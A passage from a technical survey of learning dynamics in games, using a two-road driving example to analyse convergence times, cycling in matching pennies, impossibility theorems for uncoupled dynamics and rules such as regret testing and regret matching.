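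In one dimension, if the pull has rate κ and the noise has variance σ² per unit of time, U settles into a normal distribution with variance σ²/(2κ). The strategy then has a standard deviation of √b·σ/√(2κ). A stronger pull or weaker noise narrows the spread, but only a smaller b can make it arbitrarily narrow.

Near the coin flip in the two-road game, the sum x + y behaves exactly like this under reward-inaction. It returns to 1 at rate 1/6, its noise has variance 1/18, and its standard deviation is therefore √(b/6), or 0.04 at b = 0.01. The difference u = x − y has the opposite sign in its equation:

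du = (u/6) dt + √b·dW, with noise variance 2/9.

Instead of settling, the difference grows, and the early noise grows with it. Discounted back to the start, all the noise that u will ever receive has a standard deviation of √(2b/3). If the drivers start with a lead of 0.2, as at (0.6, 0.4), noise below −0.2 sends them to the other equilibrium. A diffusion approximation that follows the drift and noise all the way to the corners gives these chances:

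| Step size b | Mornings for 13.9 units of ODE time | Chance of ending at (0, 1) instead of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 139 | 21% |
| 0.03 | 463 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 1,390 | 0.7% |
| 0.003 | 4,630 | a few in a million |

For two drivers it hardly matters who gets which road, so b = 0.1 may be good enough. If a game has a good and a bad equilibrium and the starting point was chosen to lead to the good one, b has to be small compared with the square of the starting lead. A lead ten times smaller requires a b about a hundred times smaller.

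Learning rules with two step sizes have two such scales. In *Decoupled Functional Central Limit Theorems for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) study pairs of recursions in which one step size shrinks faster than the other. They divide each error by the square root of its own step size and show that each rescaled error path converges to its own Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Learning rules that update payoff estimates quickly and strategies slowly, such as that of Leslie and Collins, have this structure. For these rules, the result suggests that the fast estimates do not worsen the order of the strategy's error, although their noise can still affect the constant.

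### How long the ODE itself takes

Every estimate so far contains the time that the ODE needs. For the two-road game with y = 1 − x, the replicator equation reduces to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)/3.

Separating the variables and integrating gives the time from x₀ to x₁ as

t = 3·ln(h(x₁)/h(x₀)), where h(x) = (2x − 1)²/(x(1 − x)).

From 0.6 to 0.95, h rises from 0.167 to 17.05, so t = 3 · ln 102.3, or about 13.9 units. At b = 0.01, that is about 1,390 mornings if both drivers update every morning, and about twice as many if only one does.

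Going from 0.6 to 0.8 takes 7.8 units, more than half of this time. The drivers move slowly there because both roads are almost equally good when the other driver is close to even odds. Starting at 0.51 instead of 0.6 doubles the total to 27.8 units, and each further tenfold reduction of the initial lead over 0.5 adds 6·ln 10, or 13.8 units. Each tenfold reduction of the remaining error adds only 3·ln 10, or 6.9 units.

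An ODE solution that starts exactly at the coin flip stays there. In the general pattern Benaïm and Weibull describe, a population that starts exactly at an unstable rest point stays nearby for longer as N grows, while one that starts at a fixed distance from it, on a solution that leads away, leaves in finite time. Noise moves the drivers away from the coin flip, and a typical run that starts there reaches 0.95 after about 1,900 mornings at b = 0.01 and 330,000 at b = 0.0001. In ODE time, the delay grows only like 3·ln(1/b) as b shrinks.

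Bournez and Cohen conclude from their error bound that estimating a rule's convergence time is exactly the same problem as estimating its ODE's. Starting at the coin flip is a counterexample, because the ODE stays there forever, while the drivers eventually leave. The equivalence is reasonable only for starting points some distance from unstable rest points, with b small enough for that distance.

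Bournez and Cohen also estimate the times for all symmetric games with two players and two actions, leaving out degenerate cases. Let a₁ be the advantage of action 1 over action 2 when the opponent plays action 1, and a₂ the advantage of action 2 over action 1 when the opponent plays action 2. If q and r are the two players' probabilities of action 1, the replicator equation becomes

d/dt ln(q/(1 − q)) = a₁·r − a₂·(1 − r).

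If a₁ < 0 < a₂, action 2 is better whatever the opponent does, and the right-hand side never rises above −δ, where δ is the smaller of −a₁ and a₂. The time to get within ε of the equilibrium is then of order (1/δ)·ln(1/ε). The same estimate holds with the actions exchanged. The exact bound also includes the term (1/δ)·ln(q/(1 − q)), evaluated at the starting value of q. Bournez and Cohen leave this term out, but it matters if the players start close to the wrong corner.

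Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, with a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection, belongs to this class. Defecting gains 0.3 against a cooperator and 0.1 against a defector, so δ = 0.1. Starting from even odds, the probability of cooperation falls to 1% within 46 units of time. If the players start by cooperating 99% of the time, the bound is 92 units.

If a₁ and a₂ have the same sign, as in a coordination game (both positive) or the two-road game (both −1/3), the game has two strict equilibria and a mixed one between them. The mixed equilibrium is a saddle point. Solutions that start on one curve through it converge to the mixed equilibrium, and all others that start inside the square converge to a strict one. Bournez and Cohen again give a time of order (1/δ)·ln(1/ε), but δ now depends on how far the starting point is from the mixed equilibrium.

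Their method holds the opponent's lead fixed at its starting value, although that lead grows. From (0.6, 0.4), the right-hand side of the equation starts at 0.067, and keeping it at that value gives 38 time units instead of 13.9. If both drivers lean towards the same road, they first have to leave that quarter of the square, which can take much longer. From (0.55, 0.54), the ODE takes about 32 units to separate the drivers to 95%.

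For larger games, Bournez and Cohen expect the same logarithmic times near well-behaved equilibria, where the linear approximation of the ODE determines the rate of convergence. They note that nothing guarantees this elsewhere, and that a solution may pass close to many saddle points on its way.

### Following the potential directly

The factor e^{ΛT} is the weak point of any argument that compares a random path with an ODE solution. In potential games, one can avoid it by tracking the expected potential Φ, as Bournez and Cohen do in their 2009 paper. If one randomly chosen player updates per round, plain reward-inaction raises Φ by an average of exactly b·Σ_i p_i·Var_i/w_i, for every valid b. This average increase is never negative, so Φ is a submartingale. Bournez and Cohen work with costs, so their potential falls on average and is a supermartingale.

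Since Φ cannot exceed its maximum, the average gains over all rounds add up to at most Φ_max − Φ(0). This gives a bound on time. Suppose the average gain is at least g in every round until the process first enters some target set. If τ is the number of rounds that this takes, the gains before τ add up to at least g·E[τ] on average, and therefore

E[τ] ≤ (Φ_max − Φ(0))/g.

In the two-road game, Φ can rise by at most 0.16 from its value at (0.6, 0.4). The gain per morning at that point is 0.00107·b. If the gain never fell below that level along the way, the expected time at b = 0.01 would be at most 15,000 mornings. The ODE gives about 2,800 mornings, because the gain is larger along most of the path.

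The argument shows that the process must eventually spend its time where the variances are small. Those places include the bad corners, so Bournez and Cohen use their perturbed rule here. Far from the corners, the rule's random pushes can lower Φ by order b² per round, so b must be small enough for the gain of order b to outweigh this loss.

Their Theorem 5 states that with b of order ε, the process reaches an ε-equilibrium in an expected time of order F/ε, where F is the starting value of the potential in costs. But their proof supports only a bound of order F/ε², because the potential falls by order b·ε, or ε², per round.

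A single driver with a choice of two roads is enough to show that F/ε is wrong. Let the chances of arriving on time be 0.515 and 0.485, take ε = b = 0.01, and start at even odds. The driver could gain 0.015 by always taking the better road, and has to take it with a probability of 2/3 before the possible gain falls to 0.01. The average change under reward-inaction is at most 0.01 · 0.25 · 0.03 per morning, so drift alone needs at least 2,200 mornings to cover the distance. Noise alone needs about as long. If ε, b and the difference between the roads are all ten times smaller, both times become a hundred times longer, whereas F/ε allows only a factor of ten. (Bournez and Cohen define ε relative to the player's cost, which changes the constants but not the powers.)

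Even F/ε² depends on a constant, V*, that can be zero. The proof uses V* to bound the gain from below. V* is the smallest value, over all strategies, of a weighted sum of squared payoff differences. At the coin flip in the two-road game, both roads give each driver the same payoff, so every difference is zero and V* is zero. Just outside the ε-equilibria around the coin flip, the actual gain per round is of order b·ε², so with b of order ε, the hitting-time bound is of order F/ε³.

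The argument has another gap at the corners. Suppose a player at a corner could gain 0.1 by switching to one action but would lose 0.5 by switching to another. Random pushes favour both alternatives equally, so they lower the expected potential at first. It rises only after reinforcement has multiplied the probability of the better action many times over, which takes on the order of (1/b)·ln(1/b) rounds. Bournez and Cohen therefore propose measuring progress over blocks of k rounds, but they only sketch the argument and don't fix k or bound what the other players do during the block. They also extend the theorem to ordinal potential games, but the expected potential can fall in those games, as the four-driver example showed.

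The submartingale is still the better starting point for a weighted potential game in which one player updates at a time. It gives a valid bound wherever one can keep the probabilities of useful actions above a floor, and the number of rounds then grows as a power of 1/ε, with no exponential in T. For congestion games, Bournez and Cohen expect faster convergence if one additional user raises the cost of a resource by at most a constant factor, which is 2 in the two-road game. Other researchers had proved that some best-response rules reach approximate equilibria in polynomially many steps under this condition, but faster convergence of the perturbed rule remains a conjecture.

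### How fast any rule can be

Some of the slowness comes from the games themselves. Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for PLS, the class of local search problems in which each improving step is easy to check but the number of steps may be enormous. A rule that quickly found pure equilibria in all congestion games could be simulated to solve every problem in PLS efficiently, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. Allowing mixed equilibria does not remove the difficulty. *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) reports that finding any Nash equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for the class of problems in both PLS and PPAD, where PPAD is the class that contains the search for equilibria in general games.

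Babichenko and Rubinstein prove a lower bound that needs no assumption about computing power. They count the bits that players must exchange to find an equilibrium when each player knows only their own payoff function. In potential games with n players and two actions each, this can be at least 2^(c√n) bits, for some constant c > 0. For two players with N actions each, the number is at least a power of N. In an uncoupled rule, the players' actions are the only messages. With two actions each, n players send n bits per round, so a rule that finds equilibria in few rounds would also find them with few bits.

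In the two-player construction, each player picks a point in a region and mostly wants to be close to the other's point. A small extra payoff rewards points where a hidden potential function is better. Both players therefore want to move slightly toward better points while staying close to each other, so equilibria exist only near local optima of the hidden function. Each player has only part of the information about that function, so they have to keep communicating to find an equilibrium. For pure equilibria, *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (2018) had already shown that exact potential games need communication exponential in the number of players.

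These results concern exact or extremely accurate equilibria. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that best-response dynamics reach an ε-equilibrium of a potential game within order n/ε steps, because each step that gains at least ε uses up part of a limited potential. For players who see only their own payoffs, *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule that reaches an ε-equilibrium of a congestion game in a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε, the number of players and the number of resources. Being polynomial in resources is useful because a road network can have exponentially many routes. A polynomial bound also depends on the choice of rule, since the regularised leader rules that Anagnostides and colleagues studied can need exponentially many rounds in potential games even when players see all payoffs. A designer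 with many players should therefore aim for a moderate ε rather than an exact equilibrium.

Players who see only their own payoffs also need time to average out noise. Telling apart two actions whose average payoffs differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² noisy trials, even if nobody else is learning. It can take longer when the other player is learning, as *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proved for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The paper's example resembles a version of the two-road game in which the first driver wants to be alone, the second wants to share, and every payoff is a random 0 or 1.

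A small number ε of unknown sign changes the first driver's average results on road A. The second driver's equilibrium strategy is the coin flip, whatever the sign, but the first driver has to know the sign to play well. If the second driver takes A with probability 1/2 + δ, the first driver's chance of a loss on road A is

1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε.

At δ = 0 the sign of ε has no effect on this chance, so the first driver can't learn the sign. At other values of δ, each trip gives the first driver information of order (δε)² about the sign, and learning it takes a total of about 1.

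If the second driver could keep δ at 1/2, T trips would suffice to detect an ε of order T^(−1/2). But if the strategies must converge to equilibrium, δ has to shrink. If it shrinks like t^(−1/4), the sum of δ² over T trips is of order √T, and the smallest detectable ε is of order T^(−1/4). Shrinking δ faster makes learning slower. Fiegel and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on this rate in mean-square error if the second driver's actions remain unobserved.

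*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) summarizes the best possible convergence rates when players observe only their payoffs. After t rounds, the gap to equilibrium shrinks like t^(−1/2) for strategies averaged over time. For the current strategies, it shrinks like t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about ten thousand rounds for the averages, a million for the current strategies in expectation, and a hundred million with high probability.

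Fiegel and colleagues give two rules that match their lower bound. In one of them, both players explore in the same rounds and use their best estimates in the others. The players coordinate through a random number that they share at the start, so the rule isn't fully distributed. It also requires storing average strategies.

The bound applies to rules that must work in all these zero-sum games, so it does not limit reward-inaction near a strict equilibrium, where the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially in ODE time.

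If players can see each other's actions, most of the slowdown disappears, because they can estimate the whole payoff table at the usual rate. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) obtains a rate of t^(−1/2) for the current strategies with high probability, up to logarithms. Observing actions also reduces regret, the total payoff that a learner loses relative to the value of the game. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) cites a lower bound of order √T for learners who see only their rewards, which holds even for a small fixed family of games with two actions per player. With observed actions, the paper obtains regret that grows only like a power of ln T, times a constant that depends on the game. In a zero-sum setting, an engineer who can easily broadcast the actions should probably do so before tuning b.

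## Games outside the safe classes: cycles, impossibility results and other rules

If the first driver still wants a road alone but the second now wants to share, the two-road game is no longer in the classes in which the average motion settles. Sharing a road gives the first driver a payoff of 1/3 and the second 2/3, and using different roads gives the reverse. This game is called matching pennies. It has no potential, and it has no pure equilibrium because, whichever roads the drivers choose, one of them gains by switching. In its only equilibrium, each driver chooses each road with probability 1/2.

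### Circling in matching pennies

Under reward-inaction the mean ODE is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)/3,  dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1)/3.

Only the sign of the second equation differs from before. When the first driver favours road A, the second drifts towards A, which drives the first towards B, and so on. To see that this never stops, take

H = x(1 − x)·y(1 − y).

The logarithm of x(1 − x) changes at rate (1 − 2x)(1 − 2y)/3, and the logarithm of y(1 − y) changes at the opposite rate, so H stays constant along every solution. H equals 1/16 at the coin flip and falls to 0 at the edges of the square. Its level curves are closed loops, which the solutions follow forever. Near the coin flip, a loop takes 12π, or about 38, units of time, which is 3,800 mornings at b = 0.01. The quantity ln(x/(1 − x)) changes at rate (1 − 2y)/3 and returns to its starting value after each loop, so that rate averages zero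 over the loop. The time average of each driver's strategy is therefore 1/2, although the strategy never settles there.

The random process follows such a loop for any fixed stretch of time when b is small, but at a fixed b it gradually moves outwards. We can calculate how fast. If the first driver takes A and receives r, x(1 − x) becomes (1 − x)(1 − br)(x + br(1 − x)), and the other cases look similar. One driver always receives 1/3 and the other 2/3, so all four outcomes share the factor (1 − b/3)(1 − 2b/3). The remaining factors, weighted by their probabilities, add up to (1 + b/3)(1 + 2b/3). Hence

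E[H after the round] = H·(1 − b²/9)(1 − 4b²/9)

at every point of the square. On average H shrinks by a fraction of about 5b²/9 per morning. At b = 0.01 its mean halves every 12,500 mornings, or a little over three loops. At b = 0.1 it halves every 125 mornings, about a third of a loop, so the drivers reach the edge before they have gone round once or twice. Since the mean shrinks geometrically, H goes to 0 with probability 1.

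The drivers fall into the trap described earlier at the edge. All payoffs are positive, so by Chasparis's theorem they eventually repeat one corner forever. No corner is an equilibrium here, so one driver would gain 1/3 by switching but never learns this.

Stretching the payoffs to 0 and 1 removes the trap, because the losing driver then gets 0 and keeps the same strategy until they try the other road. This does not help much, because H still shrinks by a fraction b² per morning on average, and the drivers cycle around the corners, staying longer and longer at each one. At b = 0.1, a driver who wins 50 mornings in a row on one road cuts the probability of taking the other to 0.5% or less. When the opponent follows, this driver loses for about 190 mornings or more before trying the other road, and by then the opponent's probability of moving has fallen to about two in a billion.

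Shrinking steps give a third outcome. *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm* (Posch, 1994) models each player's strategy as an urn with balls of two colours. The player draws a ball to choose an action and adds as many balls of that colour as the payoff. A rescaling keeps the total at n balls in round n, so the rule is essentially reward-inaction with steps of 1/n. In two-player, two-action games without degenerate ties and without a strict equilibrium, H converges to a random value, and with positive probability the strategies circle forever. H need not vanish because, by the calculation above with b_k = 1/k, its mean converges to the starting value times the product of (1 − 1/(9k²))(1 − 4/(9k²)) over k ≥ 1, which is about 0.34.

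If the game has a strict equilibrium, the strategies converge almost surely, and the published version, *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games* (1997), identifies the limits as Nash equilibria. In the cycling case, each loop takes 38 units of ODE time, and with steps of 1/n that multiplies the number of rounds played so far by more than 10^16. A simulation of the two drivers would therefore appear to settle at an arbitrary pair of strategies. Posch simulated ten million rounds and then continued the plots with the ODE.

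### A game with three actions

With three actions per player, solutions of the ODE itself can move away from the equilibrium. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley gave an example that resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that a tie is as bad as a loss. Roads A, B and C are arranged in a circle, and a driver gets 1 if their road is the one just after the other driver's and 0 otherwise. The only equilibrium is for both drivers to choose each road with probability 1/3. Near it, under the linearised replicator equation, perturbations shrink at rate 1/6 in two directions and grow at rate 1/6 in two others, while rotating once in about 22 units of time.

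*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reports that play instead approaches a cycle of six profiles under fictitious play and many other rules, including multiplicative weights and the replicator equation. In the road version, these are the six profiles in which the drivers use different roads. One driver gets a payoff of 1 in each profile, so the drivers average 1/2 each if they win equally often, compared with 1/3 at the equilibrium.

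Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2008), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, derive a prediction from such cycles. If players give more weight to recent experience, the time average of play often converges in these games, although play itself does not. This average may be all that a road designer needs to know about traffic load.

A designer who wants the strategies themselves to settle can use the penalty-regulated rule. Its extra term subtracts T from every growth rate at the centre of these symmetric games. Without that term, the rates in matching pennies are purely imaginary, so any T > 0 makes play spiral inwards. At T = 0.1 and b = 0.01, each driver's probability of A has a standard deviation of about 0.06 around 1/2. In Shapley's game, play spirals inwards only if T > 1/6. The rest point is the exact equilibrium in both games only because that equilibrium is uniform. If the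 equilibrium were at 0.7, the rest point would shift with T.

### What Hart and Mas-Colell proved

The circling under reward-inaction could be a defect of that rule alone. The theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell excludes a cure within a large class of rules. They study smooth rules in continuous time,

dx_i/dt = F_i(x, u_i),

where x contains all players' current strategies and u_i is player i's own payoff function. Nothing requires the players to be sensible, or even to prefer higher payoffs. Take a family of games that each have one equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell call a rule Nash-convergent if, in every game of the family, all solutions reach the equilibrium and the linear approximation there has only shrinking directions. They prove that no rule of the above form is Nash-convergent on a family that contains all small perturbations of certain games.

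One of these games, due to James Jordan, has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 1/2. Each player's equilibrium probability has to make the player who wants to differ from them indifferent between the two actions, so player 1's probability depends on player 3's payoffs and not on player 1's own.

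For any y near 1/2, a small change to player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium to (y, 1/2, 1/2), where player 1 must stand still in the changed game. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled player 1 must also stand still there in the original game. Near the equilibrium, player 1's velocity therefore does not depend on player 1's own strategy, and the same holds for the other two players. The diagonal of the Jacobian matrix is zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and their real parts cannot all be negative. Under the replicator equation, with payoffs of 1 for differing and 0 for matching, the real parts are −1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

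The theorem covers the mean ODE of any smooth fully distributed rule. It does not cover rules that use random search, rules with memory beyond the current strategies, or rules that only come close to an equilibrium. Nor does it cover special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where each player can infer the other's payoffs from their own.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, then allowed random moves in discrete time and assumed that players see everyone's actions. If players condition only on the last round, no uncoupled and time-independent rule reaches pure equilibria in all games that have them. In one of their examples, only one player at a time has a reason to move, and play can never reach the equilibrium. With two rounds of memory, a simple rule suffices. If everyone repeated their actions and a player's own action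 was a best reply, that player plays it again, and otherwise the player chooses at random.

Two drivers in the original two-road game who use this rule lock onto different roads after ten mornings on average. The rule searches blindly for a profile that passes its test. If twenty players with two roads each have a single pure equilibrium, they must hit that one profile out of about a million twice in a row, which takes about 10^12 rounds.

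### Payoff-only rules and the limits of observation

Players who see only their own payoffs cannot use such a test, because they do not know whether the others repeated their actions. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that even with unlimited memory, no payoff-only rule makes play converge almost surely to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. The paper also gives payoff-only rules under which play converges almost surely to an ε-equilibrium.

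A stronger statement holds for the set of all games, including those with payoff ties. Add a third player who sets a road sign to X or Y and always receives 1/2. In one game, sign X makes the two drivers play the original two-road game and sign Y makes them play matching pennies. In a second game, the signs have the opposite effect. Both games have pure equilibria, but only under the sign that selects the two-road game. The third player's payoffs are the same in both games, so their behaviour follows the same probabilities in both. They cannot show X more than half the time and also Y more than half the time, so in at least one of the games pure equilibrium play cannot take up nearly all rounds.

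The obstacle is that nobody can signal to the third player. Talebi lists Babichenko's further theorems, which show how little extra information would help in games without ties. If the players know how many of them there are, or if each knows their own index number, a payoff-only rule can converge almost surely to pure equilibria in all generic games that have them. ("Generic" here leaves out games whose payoffs happen to coincide in special ways.)

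### A theorem about all continuous dynamics

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the condition that rules be uncoupled, so players may know every payoff table. They require only that the dynamics be deterministic, continuous and memoryless, so that the current profile determines all later ones. They say that the dynamics converge to equilibria if the set of Nash equilibria is exactly the chain recurrent set, the points to which play can return with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. They give a game in which no such dynamics converge in this sense.

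The preprint *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) explains the proof using a game with two players and three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. The set of all strategy profiles is a solid region without holes. If all play flowed continuously onto the equilibria, the flow would shrink this region onto the loop, which is impossible without tearing it. Charles Conley's index, an algebraic measure of the shape of an attractor, makes this argument rigorous. Play from some starting points must therefore stay away from the equilibria, and one of those points is a rest point that is not an equilibrium.

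Equilibria rarely form a ring, so Milionis and colleagues also examine how widely the theorem's topological obstacle applies. For nondegenerate games, they construct dynamics whose chain recurrent set is exactly the set of equilibria, which removes the obstacle, but their construction takes exponential time unless P = PPAD. For ε-equilibria, the obstacle returns in a set of games with positive measure, for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This is because the ε-equilibria of a slightly perturbed game can still form a ring even though its exact equilibria are isolated points.

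That second result is weaker than it sounds. Its notion of convergence also rules out moving from one approximate equilibrium to another, which many designers would tolerate, and the theorem does not cover random rules.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, propose the chain recurrent set as the prediction of play. In matching pennies under the replicator equation, small jumps lead from each loop to the next, so every point of the square is chain recurrent and the prediction excludes none of them.

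All these theorems concern the worst case. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) instead studies typical games, meaning games with randomly drawn payoffs. It shows that, when there are many players relative to the number of actions, nearly all generic games with a pure equilibrium are connected, so that best replies by one player at a time can lead from any other profile to an equilibrium. Peyton Young's best-reply rule, in which each player moves only with some probability, then converges almost surely. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) extends the conclusion to all but a tiny fraction of games with many actions, and that fraction shrinks as players are added. Convergence requires that players see each other's actions and that the game has a pure equilibrium, which matching pennies lacks.

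### Rules that escape the theorems

Each rule in the following table drops something that the theorems assume.

| Rule | What it adds or gives up | Games | Sense of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret testing, payoff-only | random search; long test periods | generic games | strategies converge almost surely |
| Trial and error | occasional experiments never stop | interdependent games with a pure equilibrium | a pure equilibrium in at least 1 − ε of rounds |
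| Higher-order replicator | extra memory, tuned to the game | isolated equilibria in which all actions have positive probability | from nearby starting points |
| Reward-inaction with barriers | settles near the equilibrium | matching pennies and the two-road game, as calculated below | play stays near a rest point |
| Single-bit signals | one broadcast bit per player per round | stochastic games with pure ε-equilibria | average regret vanishes, up to an approximation error |

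In regret testing, which Foster and Young devised, a player keeps one mixed strategy for a frame of T rounds. During the frame, the player tries each action a few times at randomly chosen moments and compares the action's average payoff with the average from the normal rounds. If some action did better by more than a tolerance ρ, the player draws a new strategy at random. Otherwise the player usually keeps the old one but redraws with a small probability. Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi extended the rule from two players to generic games with any number of players, and tightened the tolerances on a fixed schedule to get convergence to exact equilibria.

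In matching pennies with ρ = 0.05, the pairs of strategies that pass both tests cover about 9% of the square. Often only one driver fails the test and redraws, which rarely helps, because both strategies must be near 1/2 at once. The search therefore takes a few dozen frames, which is several hundred thousand mornings for a game with two players and two roads if each frame lasts 10,000 mornings, as in Talebi's simulations. The search time grows like a power of 1/ε whose exponent is proportional to the total number of actions in the game. The players must also keep their frames aligned, and Talebi conjectures that the version with a schedule fails if they do not.

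In Young's trial-and-error learning, a player's behavior depends on a mood rather than a strategy. A content player repeats a benchmark action and, with a small probability ε, tries another one, which becomes the new benchmark if it gives a higher payoff. If the payoff changes while the player is repeating the benchmark action, the player becomes hopeful after a rise or watchful after a fall, and waits one more round. If the payoff is still higher, the benchmark payoff rises. If it is still lower, the player becomes discontent and chooses actions at random until a payoff happens to satisfy them.

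Suppose both drivers in the original two-road game are content on road A with 1/3 each. Eventually the first driver tries B, gets 2/3 and stays. The second driver's payoff also rises to 2/3, and after one hopeful round that driver is content with it. If the first driver later experiments with A, both get 1/3 that day. The second driver becomes watchful, sees the payoff recover the next day and stays on A. The extra round of waiting protects an equilibrium against single experiments.

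The guarantee requires interdependence, meaning that any group of players can affect the payoff of somebody outside it. The player with the road sign violates this condition, since nothing the drivers do changes that player's payoff. Two-player games don't need the condition. The rule compares payoffs exactly with a benchmark, so payoffs that vary at random would keep moving players out of the content state. The probability that a discontent player accepts a new payoff also influences which equilibrium is played most. In Talebi's simulations of a game with two pure equilibria, three choices of this probability gave one of them about 13%, 47% and 72% of the rounds.

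### Memory that anticipates

Higher-order rules keep the ODE but give each player extra state variables. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) let each player respond to the payoffs plus a correction computed from those variables. An earlier rule of this type, in which players anticipate payoffs, converges to the equilibrium in the counterexample of Hart and Mas-Colell. The obstacle therefore came from combining uncoupled players with a state that contains only the strategies.

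In matching pennies, drivers can anticipate each other if each adds k times the current rate of change of road A's advantage to the advantage itself. Near the coin flip, the loops then become spirals that shrink at rate k/(36 + k²). At k = 6 this rate is 1/12, so a deviation halves in about eight units of time. Each driver reacts to where the other is heading, which cancels the delay that kept them chasing each other. A real player cannot observe the rate of change and has to estimate it, for instance by comparing the latest payoffs with a running average.

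Toonsi and Shamma prove that for any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, some higher-order replicator rule converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. The result requires a matrix of payoff slopes to be invertible, which holds in almost all games. They also use the ODE method to extend the result to players who see only their own realised payoffs.

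But the rule has to suit the game. Toonsi and Shamma construct pairs of games in which any higher-order rule that learns the mixed equilibrium of one game fails to learn that of the other. A designer who doesn't know the game therefore cannot be sure of choosing a suitable rule in advance.

Some equilibria can also be learned only by players who behave unreasonably. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that, in a coordination game with two players and two actions, gradient rules can reach the mixed equilibrium only if their internal memory is unstable. The two-road game becomes such a game if we swap the names of one driver's roads. If the drivers use a running average that forgets at rate 1/τ, the two growth rates for the difference x − y at the coin flip multiply to −1/(6τ), so one of them is positive for every k. Only a negative τ could change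 that, but then old errors in the memory grow, and a player might not find the better road even if the other driver's strategy never changed. For most purposes, this is a reason to accept the strict equilibria instead of the coin flip.

### Barriers for reward-inaction

A cheaper repair changes only the targets of reward-inaction. Instead of moving towards probability 1 for the road just taken, the driver moves towards 1 − δ, and the probability of the other road moves towards δ. These artificial barriers prevent absorption at the corners, and they also change the ODE, which becomes

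dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u_A − u_B) + δ·[(1 − x)u_B − x·u_A].

In matching pennies the extra term makes play spiral into the coin flip at rate δ. With δ = 0.05 and b = 0.01, each driver's probability of A then varies around 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. In the original two-road game, drivers using the same rule still learn to take mostly different roads as long as δ is below 1/8. At the rest points near the strict equilibria, each driver takes the wrong road with probability z, where z(1 − z) = 2δ. That is 11% of mornings for δ = 0.05 and 2% for δ = 0.01.

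A smaller δ therefore wastes fewer trips in games with strict equilibria but weakens the pull in games without them. With a fifth of the pull, the drivers need a b five times smaller to keep the same spread around the coin flip, and so five times as many mornings per unit of ODE time. The rule stores only the strategy and requires no knowledge of the payoffs beyond their range, so it's a sensible default for someone who doesn't know whether the game is closer to two-road or to matching pennies.

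### One bit per round

If players can each send a one-bit message, they can also choose between equilibria. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026), players explore joint strategies uniformly at random. After evaluating a joint strategy, each player broadcasts "content" or "discontent". A player always broadcasts "discontent" if they could gain more than their own tolerance by switching, and otherwise broadcasts "content" with a probability that rises with their payoff. Everyone can broadcast "content" only at an approximate equilibrium, and this happens most often at the equilibrium with the highest welfare. The players then commit to the joint strategy for which everyone most often broadcast "content".

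In the Typewriter Game with payoffs divided by 5, the better equilibrium pays each player 0.8 and the worse one 0.6. If each player without a better alternative broadcasts "content" with probability 0.01^(1 − U), where U is the player's payoff, both players broadcast it in 16% of the rounds at the better equilibrium and in 2.5% at the worse one. Lowering the base from 0.01 increases the ratio between these two frequencies but makes both of them smaller.

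Kiremitci and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the expected welfare loss relative to the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, up to an approximation error from the exploration parameters. Their result covers stochastic games, in which actions also change a state that persists into later rounds. The players communicate little but must explore a lot, because the number of joint strategies grows exponentially with the number of players. Every player must also work out how good their alternatives were against each joint strategy.

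No rule avoids this growth in general. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that uncoupled players with two actions each can need a number of rounds exponential in the number of players just to reach an ε-equilibrium, even when they see one another's actions.

### Aiming at correlated equilibrium

Aiming for a weaker target, a correlated equilibrium, avoids the exponential scaling. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions such that, if a mediator drew a joint action from it and told each player only their own part, no player would gain by doing something else. In the two-road game, one example is a coin flip that decides which driver takes A and which takes B. In Shapley's game, the six profiles of the cycle, each with probability 1/6, also form a correlated equilibrium. A driver told to take road B knows that the other is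 on A or C with equal probability. Roads A and B each win half the time and road C never wins, so switching does not help.

Talebi describes Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching rule. Suppose a player has just played action j. For every other action k, the player computes a regret, which is how much more they would have earned on average if they had played k each time they played j. The player then switches to k with probability proportional to its regret, if that is positive, and otherwise plays j again. If everyone follows this rule, the empirical distribution of joint play converges almost surely to the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game.

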